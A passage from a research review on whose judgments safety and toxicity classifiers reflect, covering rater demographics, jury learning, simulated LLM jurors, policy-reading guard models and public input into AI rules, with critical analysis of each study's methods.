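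Raters gave higher harm ratings to prompts about harm to children, self-harm and crime. Those who had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more often gave higher ratings overall, while raters who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation did not have a significant effect on their own. But Li and colleagues coded race only as "White" or "other", so they could not detect differences between, say, Black and Asian raters.

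The 2% figure understates how much people differ, partly because of the study's design. A rater's traits are the same for all 150 prompts, so they can explain only why one person's ratings are higher on average than another's. Suppose one person rates weapons prompts at 80 and sex prompts at 20, and another does the reverse. They disagree on every prompt, but both average 50, so their traits explain none of the disagreement. The prompts also ranged from harmless to criminal, so much of the variation in ratings was between prompts rather than between people.

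To capture disagreements like the one about weapons and sex, the team let raters' traits change the weight of each prompt feature. Some effects were significant, but all were small. White raters, for example, gave slightly more weight to harm to children. The largest effect moved a rating by less than 4% of a standard deviation when both the trait and the feature were one standard deviation above average.

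The rise from 2% to 7% is less certain than it looks. The model's 24 predictors were selected from 91 candidates (13 traits and their 78 possible pairs) to fit only 100 people. Even 24 random predictors would be expected to account for about 24% of the differences between 100 people's averages. The trait models also had no separate baseline for each rater, so they treated one person's 150 ratings as independent evidence about that person's traits, which makes chance patterns look significant.

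### Learning from a person's own ratings

Li and colleagues then tested how well AI models could predict each person's ratings of 50 prompts. Some models first saw ratings of the other 100 prompts, either the person's own or the average across raters. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Information about the ratings | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | The person's own ratings of 100 prompts | 0.196 |
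| GPT-4.1 | A written summary of the person's values, inferred from those ratings | 0.233 |
| GPT-4.1 | Average ratings of the same 100 prompts | 0.254 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 0.263 |
| WildGuard, as a probability | None | 0.364 |
| Random guesses | None | 0.386 |
| WildGuard, as a yes-or-no label | None | 0.403 |

The appendix explains that the team scored every model against each person's own ratings. The headings "individual" and "aggregated" in the paper's results describe only the ratings that the model learned from. The error of 0.254 therefore includes the difference between each person's ratings and the average, which better knowledge of the average cannot remove. Thirteen language models that saw average ratings all had errors between 0.250 and 0.273, so they were probably close to the lowest error possible from knowing only the average.

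Using a person's own ratings cut the prediction error by 23%. Some of this improvement may come from learning how strict the person is, or whether they use the ends of the scale, rather than what they value. A useful comparison would shift each prompt's average rating by how much stricter or more lenient the person usually is. If that did nearly as well, a filter would need only one number per user, the size of that shift.

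The probabilities from WildGuard, the guard model trained largely on GPT-4's labels, predicted harm ratings better than its yes-or-no labels did. This is partly because a label counts as 0 or 1 and so misses a rating of 0.5 by 0.5, while a probability can fall in between. The labels did worse than random guessing. Even the probabilities were not clearly useful here, because if the random guesses were spread evenly over the scale, always answering 0.5 would have given an error of at most 0.37. But WildGuard's developers trained it to decide whether a prompt is harmful, and it could do that well while predicting degrees of harm badly.

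### Models that use demographic profiles

The prediction test did not include a model given only a person's demographic profile. Other researchers have built models that use demographic profiles, usually together with each rater's past votes.

*Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) presents DiADEM, a neural network that predicts how raters will vote by combining a representation of the text with a demographic profile of the rater. The network represents each demographic characteristic separately and learns how much weight to give it. Training adds an extra penalty when the predictions for an item vary more or less than the real votes did.

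On DICES, DiADEM's predicted disagreement correlated with the actual disagreement at 0.75. DiADEM outperformed other neural networks and language models prompted to judge the conversations, including some that reasoned step by step. It gave race and age the most weight, both on DICES and on a dataset about political offense.

With a score of 0.75, DiADEM can identify which conversations divide people, but it may not need any information about the raters to do so. Kohli's classifier, trained on soft labels from the larger part of DICES, reached 0.77 on a similar measure without such information. The two tests differ too much to compare directly. A stronger test of whether demographic information helps would be to assign each rater somebody else's profile and check whether DiADEM got worse.

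Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, give groups a larger role in the model's structure. Their network, DEM-MoE, contains several small subnetworks called experts. For each judgment, it uses the text, the rater's profile and a learned representation of that rater to choose two or three experts, then predicts the rating from their weighted outputs. The idea is that people with similar backgrounds may judge texts similarly, so different experts can specialize in different groups.

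Xu and colleagues compared DEM-MoE with five alternatives on five datasets. The first used only the text, the second used only the identities of the raters and items, and the third combined the text with each rater's identity. The fourth was a Llama model fine-tuned on the text and a written profile. The fifth was jury learning, which predicts how each member of a simulated jury would vote. DEM-MoE did best for every demographic group on a large toxicity dataset, but the Llama model did better on DICES.

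They attribute the DICES result to a weak link between demographics and ratings, and the same two experts handled nearly every group in that dataset. An appendix presents DICES as one of DEM-MoE's clearest successes, but it compares DEM-MoE with jury learning and two simpler models, not with Llama. The DICES data also included all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for low-quality work. If a rater gave every conversation the same label, a model could predict their labels from their past ones but probably not from their age or race.

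### The ecological fallacy

Inferring what an individual thinks from the average of their group is called the ecological fallacy. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group call a message unsafe. Guessing each person's vote from their group would be right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and group membership would explain just 4% of the variation in votes, even though a gap of 20 percentage points would be striking in a survey.

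*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether group information improves predictions for people whose past ratings are available. It used 111,780 toxicity ratings from 5,002 people, part of the dataset in which LGBTQ+ raters were more likely to call comments toxic. One model had a separate output for each rater. A second added a layer for each group, shared by its members, and a third kept those layers but assigned people to groups at random.

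The real groups gave no significant advantage over either alternative. For women, the three models' F1 scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 out of 100, and the model with random groups scored highest. Orlikowski and colleagues tested only one characteristic at a time, so they could not rule out that combinations, such as age and education, would help.

DEM-MoE's best results came from the same toxicity dataset, which seems to contradict this finding. But its baselines did not include DEM-MoE with shuffled profiles, so the advantage could come from the expert structure rather than the profiles. Also, only 40% of the raters in its toxicity data appeared in both training and testing, and profiles may be more useful for raters the model has not seen.

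A follow-up study, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), examined both possibilities by fine-tuning Llama 3 on five datasets, including DICES-350 without the 19 removed raters. The model received each text either alone or with the rater's demographic profile (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number for the rater, or both.

When the same raters appeared in training and testing, profiles improved the predictions, but ID numbers improved them much more. Adding profiles to the ID numbers made no substantial difference. When the raters in the test were new, neither helped much. The team found that profiles had mainly improved predictions for people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the test data. The model had apparently used descriptions such as "a woman, 55 to 64 years old" to identify individual raters, and had learned how each of them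 rated.

Profiles may still help predict strangers' judgments. In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) tested hate-speech models on new raters and new comments across 1,400 random divisions of one dataset. Profiles tended to help when raters had mostly agreed on the training comments but disagreed on the test comments. They also tended to help when the training set was larger or included the new raters' combinations of characteristics. In a favorable case, the chance of ranking a hateful comment above a harmless one rose from 64.7% to 66.0% with real profiles and fell to 64.5% with shuffled ones. In two less favorable cases, real profiles made no difference.

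Cai and Zafarani therefore recommend using a profile only to adjust predictions when the text alone leaves the model uncertain. Describing the rater in a prompt to an untrained language model is riskier, and lowered this ranking score in five of their six tests. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) also warns that adding more attributes can reduce a model's agreement with people.

### Choosing and checking raters

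Group differences can matter when a developer recruits raters, even if they barely help to predict one person's vote. In the example with a gap of 20 points, a pool with four times as many people from the more lenient group would have a soft label of 0.44. Reversing the proportions would raise it to 0.56 and change the majority verdict. The difference between the groups remains in a big pool, where individual differences within each group largely average out.

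Developers usually recruit raters by age, gender and ethnicity. In PluriHarms, education, social media use and experience of online abuse were among the stronger predictors of strictness, so it may be worth asking raters about these too. The study had only 100 raters, which is a reason to test these characteristics in a larger sample before setting quotas for them.

Demographic information could also make quality checks fairer. The Dawid-Skene method can discount the labels of a group with a consistent minority view. *NUTMEG* (2025) introduces a method that uses raters' backgrounds to remove careless labels while keeping systematic disagreement between groups. Such a method could still mistake a thoughtful rater who disagrees with their own group for a careless one. A developer could reduce that risk by showing raters the same item twice and checking whether their answers match.

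A classifier trained on soft labels can predict which messages will be contested. But a developer must predict individual people's judgments to know who will dissent or to change whose judgments count.

### Stereotypes and private records

A model that predicts opinions from demographics can turn weak averages into stereotypes. Xu, Derricks and colleagues also had language models generate ratings for people with particular profiles to fill gaps in the data. One sample answer in their instructions for DICES begins, "As an older adult, I see no issue here". A language model that follows this example will tend to generate an opinion presented as typical of older adults, whether or not age is relevant.

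The invented ratings sometimes improved DEM-MoE's predictions, including on DICES. But profiles chosen at random helped more than profiles chosen to add diverse views, so the benefit may have come from the extra data rather than from better representation. The team warns that such ratings can oversimplify minority groups' views and should never replace real people's ratings.

Privacy is another reason to limit what is collected about raters. Since a model can recognize raters by their profiles, a person could too. PluriHarms records religion, politics, income, sexual orientation and other characteristics for only 100 people. Most combinations are probably unique, so anyone who knew enough about a participant could find their answers, even without names in the dataset. Orlikowski and colleagues argue that additional information about raters is sometimes irrelevant and that collecting it may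 violate their privacy. Their results suggest that sensitive characteristics add little when a model already has a rater's past ratings.

Past ratings can be sensitive too. A filter that learned from a user's answers to 100 questions about sex, drugs, politics and self-harm would hold a detailed record of that person's moral views. The operator would need to protect the record and let the user delete it.

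### Personal filters and harm to other people

The most ambitious use of individual prediction is a filter that applies each user's own standard. It would predict how harmful the user would consider a message and block the message if the predicted harm exceeded a threshold the user sets. This would avoid the problem with Oesterling and colleagues' combined rules, under which any group's objection would block a reply for everyone.

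Current predictions seem too inaccurate for a personalized filter to work smoothly near the user's threshold. Suppose a user wants to block anything they would rate above 50 out of 100, and the filter predicts a rating of 70. If GPT-4.1's errors roughly follow a bell curve, there is about a 21% chance that the user would rate the message below 50. If the model predicts from average ratings instead of the user's own, the chance is about 27%. Personalization would prevent some mistakes, but the user would first have to rate many prompts. When Li and colleagues showed the model only 10 or 20 of a person's ratings, it predicted more accurately from ratings of prompts similar to the new one than from randomly chosen ones. But they picked the similar prompts from the 100 that the person had already rated, so this does not show that users could rate fewer.

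A more serious problem is that many of the harms in PluriHarms would fall on people other than the user. A person may reasonably decide how much swearing or gore to see, but their tolerance for child trafficking doesn't entitle them to assistance with it. A filter that relaxed its rules for users who saw little harm in such requests would be most lenient with some of the people it is most important to stop. Anyone who wanted dangerous instructions could also rate everything as harmless during setup.

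Personal settings are therefore easiest to justify when the user bears the harm, or when the settings only make the filter stricter for that user. Self-harm is an exception, because a person in crisis may be a poor judge of what is safe for them to read. A common minimum standard would have to apply to harms to others, whatever the user thinks.

Insults and stereotypes raise a harder question because the group they target may never see a private conversation but may encounter the text if the user publishes it. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein built a model that identifies which group a text targets and predicts how its members would rate the text, even if they are a small share of the raters. This is a more defensible use of group information than guessing one user's opinion from their demographics, because it estimates the views of the group as a whole. A developer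 would still have to decide how many members of the targeted group must object before the filter blocks the text.

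## Jury learning: choosing whose votes count

A classifier trained on majority labels follows the judgment of whoever happened to rate the data. An article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) calls these raters an "implicit jury". In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed that a filter's operator should choose the jury openly instead. The operator might specify a jury of six women and six men, divided evenly among four racial groups. Software then predicts how people who fit those descriptions would rate a message, and the filter uses the predicted ratings to determine whether to block it.

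### From past ratings to a verdict

The system starts with a rater-level model, which predicts how each person in a dataset would rate a new comment. Gordon and colleagues borrowed the method from recommender systems, which use a customer's past film ratings to predict whether they will like another film. A film usually has some ratings, but a new comment has none, so the model has to rely on the comment's text.

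The model combines three inputs. One represents the text and comes from BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets. Another represents the individual rater, and the third represents the rater's groups, such as "female" or "conservative". From these, a neural network predicts the person's rating on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The group input helps when a person has rated few comments, and the individual input lets a prediction depart from the group's average. The system then reaches a verdict as follows:

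1. The operator fills twelve seats, describing each by traits such as race, gender and politics, or naming a particular rater.
2. The model predicts how the raters in the dataset would rate the comment.
3. The system draws raters at random to match the seats and averages their predicted ratings. It does this for 100 juries.
4. The median of the 100 averages is the verdict. In the team's tests, 1 ("slightly toxic") or more counted as toxic.

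The median limits the damage if the model has misjudged a few raters, but not if it is wrong about most of them. The system also shows the operator how the juries split, for instance that 85% of them found the comment toxic.

Averaging ratings lets a minority of jurors outweigh the majority by giving high ratings. If three jurors rate a comment 4 and nine rate it 0, the average is 1 and the comment counts as toxic. If a filter needs only a yes-or-no answer, the system can instead take a majority vote within each jury. The same jury would then allow the comment by nine votes to three.

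The system can also find the smallest change in seats that would reverse a verdict. It minimizes the sum of the squared changes in each group's seats, while keeping the total at twelve and moving the average across the threshold. For example, if the model predicts an average rating of 0.7 from group A and 1.7 from group B, a jury of nine from A and three from B averages 0.95, so the comment passes. Giving one of A's seats to B raises the average to 1.03 and reverses the verdict.

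Who gets the jury seats can also depend on the comment. In one of the team's examples, women get six seats when a tweet contains the hashtag #metoo. Somebody still has to decide which group a comment concerns, which is hard when the comment sets two groups against each other.

### Seats and voting rules

Juries with the same seat allocation can still reach different verdicts. In the earlier example, 20% of group A and 90% of group B call a message unsafe. If each group gets six seats, 55% of jurors will vote "unsafe" on average, but only about 52% of juries will reach the seven votes needed for a majority. Another 30% will split six to six.

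| Seats for group B | Juries that block if six votes are enough | If seven are needed | If eight are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 30% | 10% |
| 6 | 83% | 52% | 22% |
| 7 | 94% | 76% | 43% |

Changing the required number of votes by one affects the result slightly more than moving one seat from one group to another. An operator could therefore announce a jury split equally between the groups and still largely decide the outcome by choosing how ties are resolved.

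In such a close case, the same message could pass on one run and fail on the next, even when the system samples many juries. The median of 100 juries would fall short of seven votes about 35% of the time, and the median of 1,000 juries about 7% of the time.

### The raters behind the jurors

Gordon and colleagues tested the system on the dataset from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021). The dataset contains 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan, with five ratings each. The 17,280 raters lived in the United States and were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Most rated 20 comments. About 71% were White and not Hispanic, 16% identified as LGBTQ+ and 1% were non-binary.

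Kumar and colleagues chose comments they expected to divide raters. In a pilot, raters disagreed most about comments that Perspective scored between 0.5 and 0.8, so half of the dataset comes from that range. All five raters gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. Even among comments that Perspective scored 0.9 or higher, the median rater found only about half to be at least "moderately toxic". Jigsaw had told developers to expect nine in ten people to object at that score. Counting "slightly toxic" ratings would have narrowed the gap between that guidance and the raters' judgments.

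Some of the traits that best predicted strictness are not obvious criteria for choosing a jury. With other factors held constant, people who considered religion very important had 84% higher odds of calling a comment toxic than people who considered it unimportant. People who had been targets of online abuse had 48% higher odds than those who had not. The odds were only 13% higher for members of racial or ethnic minorities, and neither women nor non-binary people differed significantly from men.

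Kumar and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, giving each person their own threshold for Perspective's scores. This raised accuracy to 68%, from 37% with one threshold for everybody, while separate thresholds for demographic groups reached 44% at best. The personal thresholds look better than they should because the shared threshold was a weak baseline. Only 35% of the comments above it were ones the rater did not want to see, so a filter that blocked nothing would have been more accurate.

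### Juries composed by moderators

To see what juries people would choose, Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of online communities, mainly on Discord and Reddit. Each moderator read sample comments and composed a jury for an imaginary platform, choosing its mix of gender, race and political affiliation. Two used the "Other" option to mean "anyone", so the results cover 16 juries.

The dataset's implicit jury is 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times its share of non-White jurors, or about nine seats out of twelve. They had 31.5 times its share of non-binary jurors, a ratio that is large mainly because the dataset's share was so small. If that share was 1%, the moderators gave non-binary people nearly four seats. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted.

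On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the decisions of a standard classifier trained on the raters' combined labels. It is unclear how much of this came from the juries' composition. The two systems use different models, so their decisions would have differed on some comments even if the juries had matched the mix of raters in the dataset, and the paper does not report that comparison. The reversed comments were more contested than the rest (two random raters disagreed about them 46% of the time, against 37%), but the decisions of any two imperfect models tend to differ on borderline comments.

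The paper also does not report whether the juries mostly made the filter stricter or more lenient. Six moderators expected more comments to count as toxic. There is some reason to doubt this, because Kumar and colleagues found that race and gender had little effect on average strictness, and the moderators could not choose jurors by religion or experience of abuse.

Which people happen to rate a comment may matter as much as the moderators' choices did. In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford AI researchers develop new algorithm for more inclusive content moderation*, Gordon estimated that something like 40% of a toxicity dataset's labels would flip if different randomly chosen people rated it. That estimate is too high for Kumar and colleagues' data, because two random raters disagree 36% of the time and the majorities of two panels would disagree less often. But with five raters per panel, the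 36% rate implies that at least 16% of majority labels would flip.

### How well the model knows its jurors

The best evidence for jury learning is that it predicts jurors' ratings much better than a standard classifier does. For jurors the moderators chose, its predictions were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier. For all raters in the test data, the errors were 0.61 and 0.90, so the standard classifier was less accurate for the people the moderators wanted to include than for raters overall. Its error was also much larger for Black raters (1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83), while jury learning's errors for the two groups were similar (0.65 and 0.62).

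Most of the improvement came from information about individual raters. A version of the model given only raters' groups had an error of 0.81, so group traits account for less than a third of the gain. The operator chooses jurors by group, but the predictions are accurate largely because the model was trained on those particular people's ratings of other comments, and they probably don't include the platform's own users.

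This dependence may explain why jury learning did poorly in one of Xu and colleagues' tests of DEM-MoE. Jury learning was often the second-best method, but it did much worse on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data, which Gordon's team had used to develop it. Many raters in that test had no past ratings for the model to use.

Gordon and colleagues also checked the predictions for whole juries, using 550 comments with ten ratings each. The predicted average was off by 0.27. If the errors for the ten jurors were independent and about as large as usual, averaging would have reduced them to about 0.19. The model therefore seems to make some of the same errors for many jurors, and sampling more juries cannot remove those.

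### A jury that never met

Gordon and colleagues describe jury learning as a form of procedural justice. Their claims concern the process, and they do not promise fair outcomes. Jury learning differs from a court's process in several ways that affect its legitimacy.

Members of a court jury hear the case, argue about it and can change their minds, but the people whose votes the model predicts never saw the comment being judged. They agreed to read toxic comments for a research survey that paid $1 and took a median of 13 minutes, which is different from agreeing to judge every later comment on a platform. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge borrowing only two features of a jury: a group that votes and a way of selecting it. They cite work suggesting that juries of platform members can make decisions seem more legitimate, but the jurors in that work took part in the decisions.

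The raters could also call a comment toxic without wanting it removed. Kumar and colleagues asked them how toxic each comment was, and separately whether they wanted to see it and whether a platform should allow it. The raters did not want to see 37% of the comments they rated at least "slightly toxic", and in 70% of those cases they also thought nobody else should see the comment. Thirty percent of raters would never have removed anything. A filter that blocks whenever the jury's average reaches "slightly toxic" would therefore remove many comments that its jurors would have left up.

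In jury learning, the company operating the classifier can choose the jurors alone and look at the predicted verdicts first, whereas in American courts the two sides contest the selection. Three of the moderators explained their choices partly by what they expected a group to find toxic. The search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse its verdict is meant to show how fragile the verdict is, but an operator could also use it to find which seat to change to get the verdict it wanted.

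Gordon and colleagues reply that every classifier already follows somebody's judgments, and that an explicit choice can at least be inspected. They want operators to publish the makeup of their juries and offer a public version of the tool so that anyone can see how a different jury would have voted. People could then challenge a jury, much as American lawyers can object when the other side removes jurors on forbidden grounds. They also warn that platforms might use a jury to avoid blame, and insist that the operator remains responsible.

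This is a good answer to anyone who prefers the usual majority vote. Nobody chose a 74% White jury to suit a particular platform, and users could not object to a choice they could not see. It is a weaker answer to the question of why the operator may choose at all. Publishing the jury's makeup is voluntary, and users who dislike it cannot change it. In the paper's own example, though, the founder of an imaginary news-sharing site invites members to try out juries and agree on one. That jury would have a better claim to speak for the community, but the claim would come from the members' agreement, which would not require this particular software.

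Some groups have too few raters to fill a jury seat, and openness about whose votes count does not solve this. About 1% of the 17,280 raters, or 170 people, are non-binary, and if race and gender were unrelated in the pool, only about 50 of them would belong to a racial or ethnic minority. The team's test data included 54 Hispanic conservative men. The interface rejects a seat if too few raters fit its description, and the researchers dropped about 4% of the moderators' seats for this reason. Jury learning can therefore leave out people with the rarest combinations of traits, who are also the people a majority vote is most likely to ignore.

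*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticizes "jury pluralism", arguing that many people may contribute opinions without the output reflecting their variety. Gordon and colleagues' interface shows the dissenting votes to the operator, but not to the person whose comment is removed.

### Juries of language models

Several later projects replace the modeled raters with role-playing language models, which removes the need for a large set of human ratings. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) has a moderator model consult "community agents", each meant to represent a group targeted by hate speech. The paper presents this as participation, although language models supply the opinions. In *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026), a manager model selects one to three expert agents for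 each message, such as a sociologist, and briefs them on one user's sensitivities, so language models both choose the jury and cast its votes. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) uses three language models as raters to study how views of safety differ between demographic groups.

Jury learning depends on whether a model can judge as a member of a group would. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested how well 23 open models could predict people's ratings of how polite, intimate or offensive short texts were. They compared the spread of ratings each model predicted with the real spread in a demographic group, first with no profile in the prompt and then with an instruction to answer as a member of that group. Without a profile, the models matched White and college-educated raters best.

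Adding a profile often made predictions worse for models trained to follow instructions, the kind a developer would normally use. When these models judged offensiveness as a Black person, their similarity to Black raters fell by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is like moving 30% of the predicted ratings one point further from the real ones on a five-point scale. The drop was 0.035 for both women and Asian raters, and 0.087 for Black women, the largest in the study.

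The models seem to have followed a stereotype of who takes offense. Women rated the comments almost exactly as the whole pool did, but a female profile raised the models' average ratings by 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Black raters rated the comments 0.052 more offensive than average, but a Black profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Each text had only about six ratings, so the spread of human ratings within a group is a rough estimate. But a second measure, which checked only whether the model's most likely answer matched the group's most common one, supported the comparisons between groups. An operator who gave extra seats to simulated Black women could therefore get a filter that represents real Black women less well than a model with no profile would. Gordon's system is less prone to this problem because it learns from real ratings by members of each group.

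Choosing models from different companies does not seem to supply the missing views. *StereoTales* (2026) compared how 23 models and 247 people in the United Kingdom rated the harmfulness of 1,580 stereotypes. The models disagreed with one another less than the people did and gave the highest harm rating about a third as often. Models from American, European and Chinese developers also tended to differ from the people on the same demographic attributes.

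A jury of models can still be useful when a question has a right answer. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) combines nine small models and scores them against a single correct answer to each question, so disagreement among them is something to overcome. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) takes a similar approach to harmful posts about US elections, and finds that a majority vote among models is more consistent than human raters. But it also reports that people's worldviews affected how they labeled the posts, so the models may be more consistent only because they leave out some of those worldviews.

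Simulated jurors do not necessarily deliberate, either. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) used language models as jurors in criminal cases and found that their votes followed ideology and affinity with the defendant. It left out the discussion in which a real jury tries to reach a unanimous verdict.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) stays closer to the original idea. It proposes a "sliding-window jury", in which a developer regularly recruits new human raters, models their preferences and retires the earlier ones. This would keep the jury up to date, whereas Gordon's jurors keep the opinions they had when surveyed. The developer would also draw raters at random from the current population, so the operator would no longer assign seats by group, though somebody must still define the population. The experiments used simulated historical data, so nobody has yet shown that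 the method works with successive groups of real raters.

No platform appears to have announced a filter that runs on jury learning. The Undersight Board, a project that draws on the technique, aims to simulate communities' decisions about online content. Its organizers work with those communities to design the prompts for their language models, which gives people a say in how the models portray them. The project also aims to spare real people from reading harmful posts, but some community members would still have to read and vote on posts to check that the simulated members vote as real ones would.

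## Written policies and public input: who may set the standard

Jury learning lets an operator choose whose votes a filter should predict. Some newer classifiers instead take a written policy from the operator along with each message and assess whether the message violates it. The operator can then change the standard by editing the policy instead of collecting new labels and retraining. With these classifiers, much of the dispute over whose judgment counts is about who writes the policy.

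### Classifiers that read the policy

OpenAI released two such models in October 2025, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the models reason step by step about how the policy applies and return a conclusion along with the reasoning. The developer "always decides what policy to use", so a gaming forum could use one to find posts about cheating, and a review site could use one to find fake reviews.

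In its hardest test of the gpt-oss-safeguard models, OpenAI gave them several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the gold labels for all of them. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies. If each test used five policies and the errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy, but OpenAI does not give the number of policies.

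The larger model's F1 score was 82.9 on OpenAI's public moderation set and 79.3 on ToxicChat. Qwen3Guard, which is much smaller and learned a fixed policy, scored 81.3 and 82.8 in its loose mode. The advantage of reading a policy is therefore flexibility more than accuracy. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that reasoning about every message takes a lot of time and computing power. For subjects such as self-harm, its own systems first use small conventional classifiers to select messages for the reasoning model to review. The reasoning model never applies the written policy to messages those classifiers miss, so the labels used to train them still matter.

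In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models for the same job. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand these to 5,000, and combined the rules into 40,000 policies. The rules range from "Do not discuss religion" to "Do not give discounts". Language models then wrote conversations for the policies, and GPT-4o labeled each conversation one rule at a time, with any broken rule counting as a violation. The table shows F1 scores on six existing safety benchmarks and on the team's own test of unfamiliar policies.

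| Model | Average on safety benchmarks | Unfamiliar policies |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard (8 billion parameters) | 81.1 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.9 | 70.1 |
| GuardReasoner | 81.5 | 22.0 |
| WildGuard | 80.0 | 20.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 72.1 | 13.1 |

The older guard models recognize familiar harms well but mostly fail when an operator adds a rule of its own. DynaGuard had some advantage because it was trained on similar policies, although none of the test rules appeared in its training data. The test is also a weak guide to contested cases, because Hoover and colleagues filtered out ambiguous rules and tried to make the test examples unambiguous. Their human raters agreed on all 25 examples that they checked together.

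A policy's author has the least control where the rules are ambiguous. If an operator bans "offensive language" without mentioning quotation, the model's training will influence whether it flags a teacher who quotes a slur. DynaGuard learned from GPT-4o's labels, and OpenAI rewarded the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard for matching human experts' judgments. The operator can read the model's reasoning, but OpenAI warns that it may contain invented content that does not reflect the policy. A safer check is to run the classifier on borderline examples and write the intended answers into the policy. This may not be enough, since Sandoval and Topcu found that classifiers enforced a new clause less reliably when their training labels had not covered it.

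### Asking the public about the rules

A policy-reading filter can use a policy written by anyone, including its users or the public. The best-known attempts to involve the public have concerned a chatbot's behavior, not the filters around it, but they raise the same question of who may set the standard.

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic used Polis, an online deliberation platform, to have about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how four members of the team turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles, which the team then trained a model to follow. *C3AI* (2025) notes that the team grouped and rewrote the public's statements by hand, and that nobody had investigated how closely such models follow any single principle. The participants therefore influenced the rules,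 but the researchers controlled the final wording and the training.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the model trained on the public's principles performed at least as well as the one trained on Anthropic's. It describes this as a step toward more democratic AI but warns that the process is "a kind of rule by the majority", because the principles most participants chose would govern everyone.

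OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and a third of whom were in the United States. The survey concerned the Model Spec, a public document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Without reading the document, participants ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time.

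That figure is weaker evidence of public support than it seems. If it counts pairs of replies, guessing would produce 50% agreement, and the chance-corrected figure would be 0.60. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model was trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the preferences the model had learned rather than from the document.

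Participants and the model disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, lists what changed. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns. It did not adopt two proposals that many participants supported. One would have allowed more political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI thought could enable large-scale individualized targeting. The other would have allowed erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI deferred because it wanted more work on safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported in October that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that ChatGPT would soon produce erotica for verified adults.

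OpenAI had reasons not to simply adopt the most popular proposals. Participants ranked the replies to each prompt without weighing tradeoffs between principles, such as allowing erotica and protecting children. OpenAI's reviewers considered wider risks, but they also considered the company's product plans. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with more authority over the model. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that users and developers cannot override.

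*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later OpenAI project from the same survey, examined the reasons behind people's rankings. Participants rated criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The full dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, some of which conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion rules out unrequested religious commentary and another calls for Islamic context. A shorter "core" version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, and includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues say that the core version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among participants.

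They tested the criteria on new replies with 982 people, 297 of them new to the project. In individual comparisons, people preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time. The full and core versions matched the crowd's average ranking almost equally well (75% and 76% of comparisons). But both scores use average ratings, so this does not show that the criteria missing from the core version were unimportant to the people who wanted them. Even the full version involves a choice about whose opinion counts, because it multiplies each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of raters. A criterion rated by 16 people therefore counts twice as much as one that only its author rated equally highly.

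OpenAI keeps final authority over its Model Spec. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Some revisions come from public feedback, although the form described on OpenAI's *The Model Spec Feedback* page is closed. OpenAI argues that greater intelligence will not settle how a model should trade one value against another, so people need written rules that they can debate. That is a good reason to publish the rules, but it does not give the public a vote on them. The Model Spec also covers only the model's behavior. OpenAI treats monitoring and policy enforcement as separate layers, so the public can influence the Model Spec without influencing what OpenAI's filters block.

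### Whose decisions people accept

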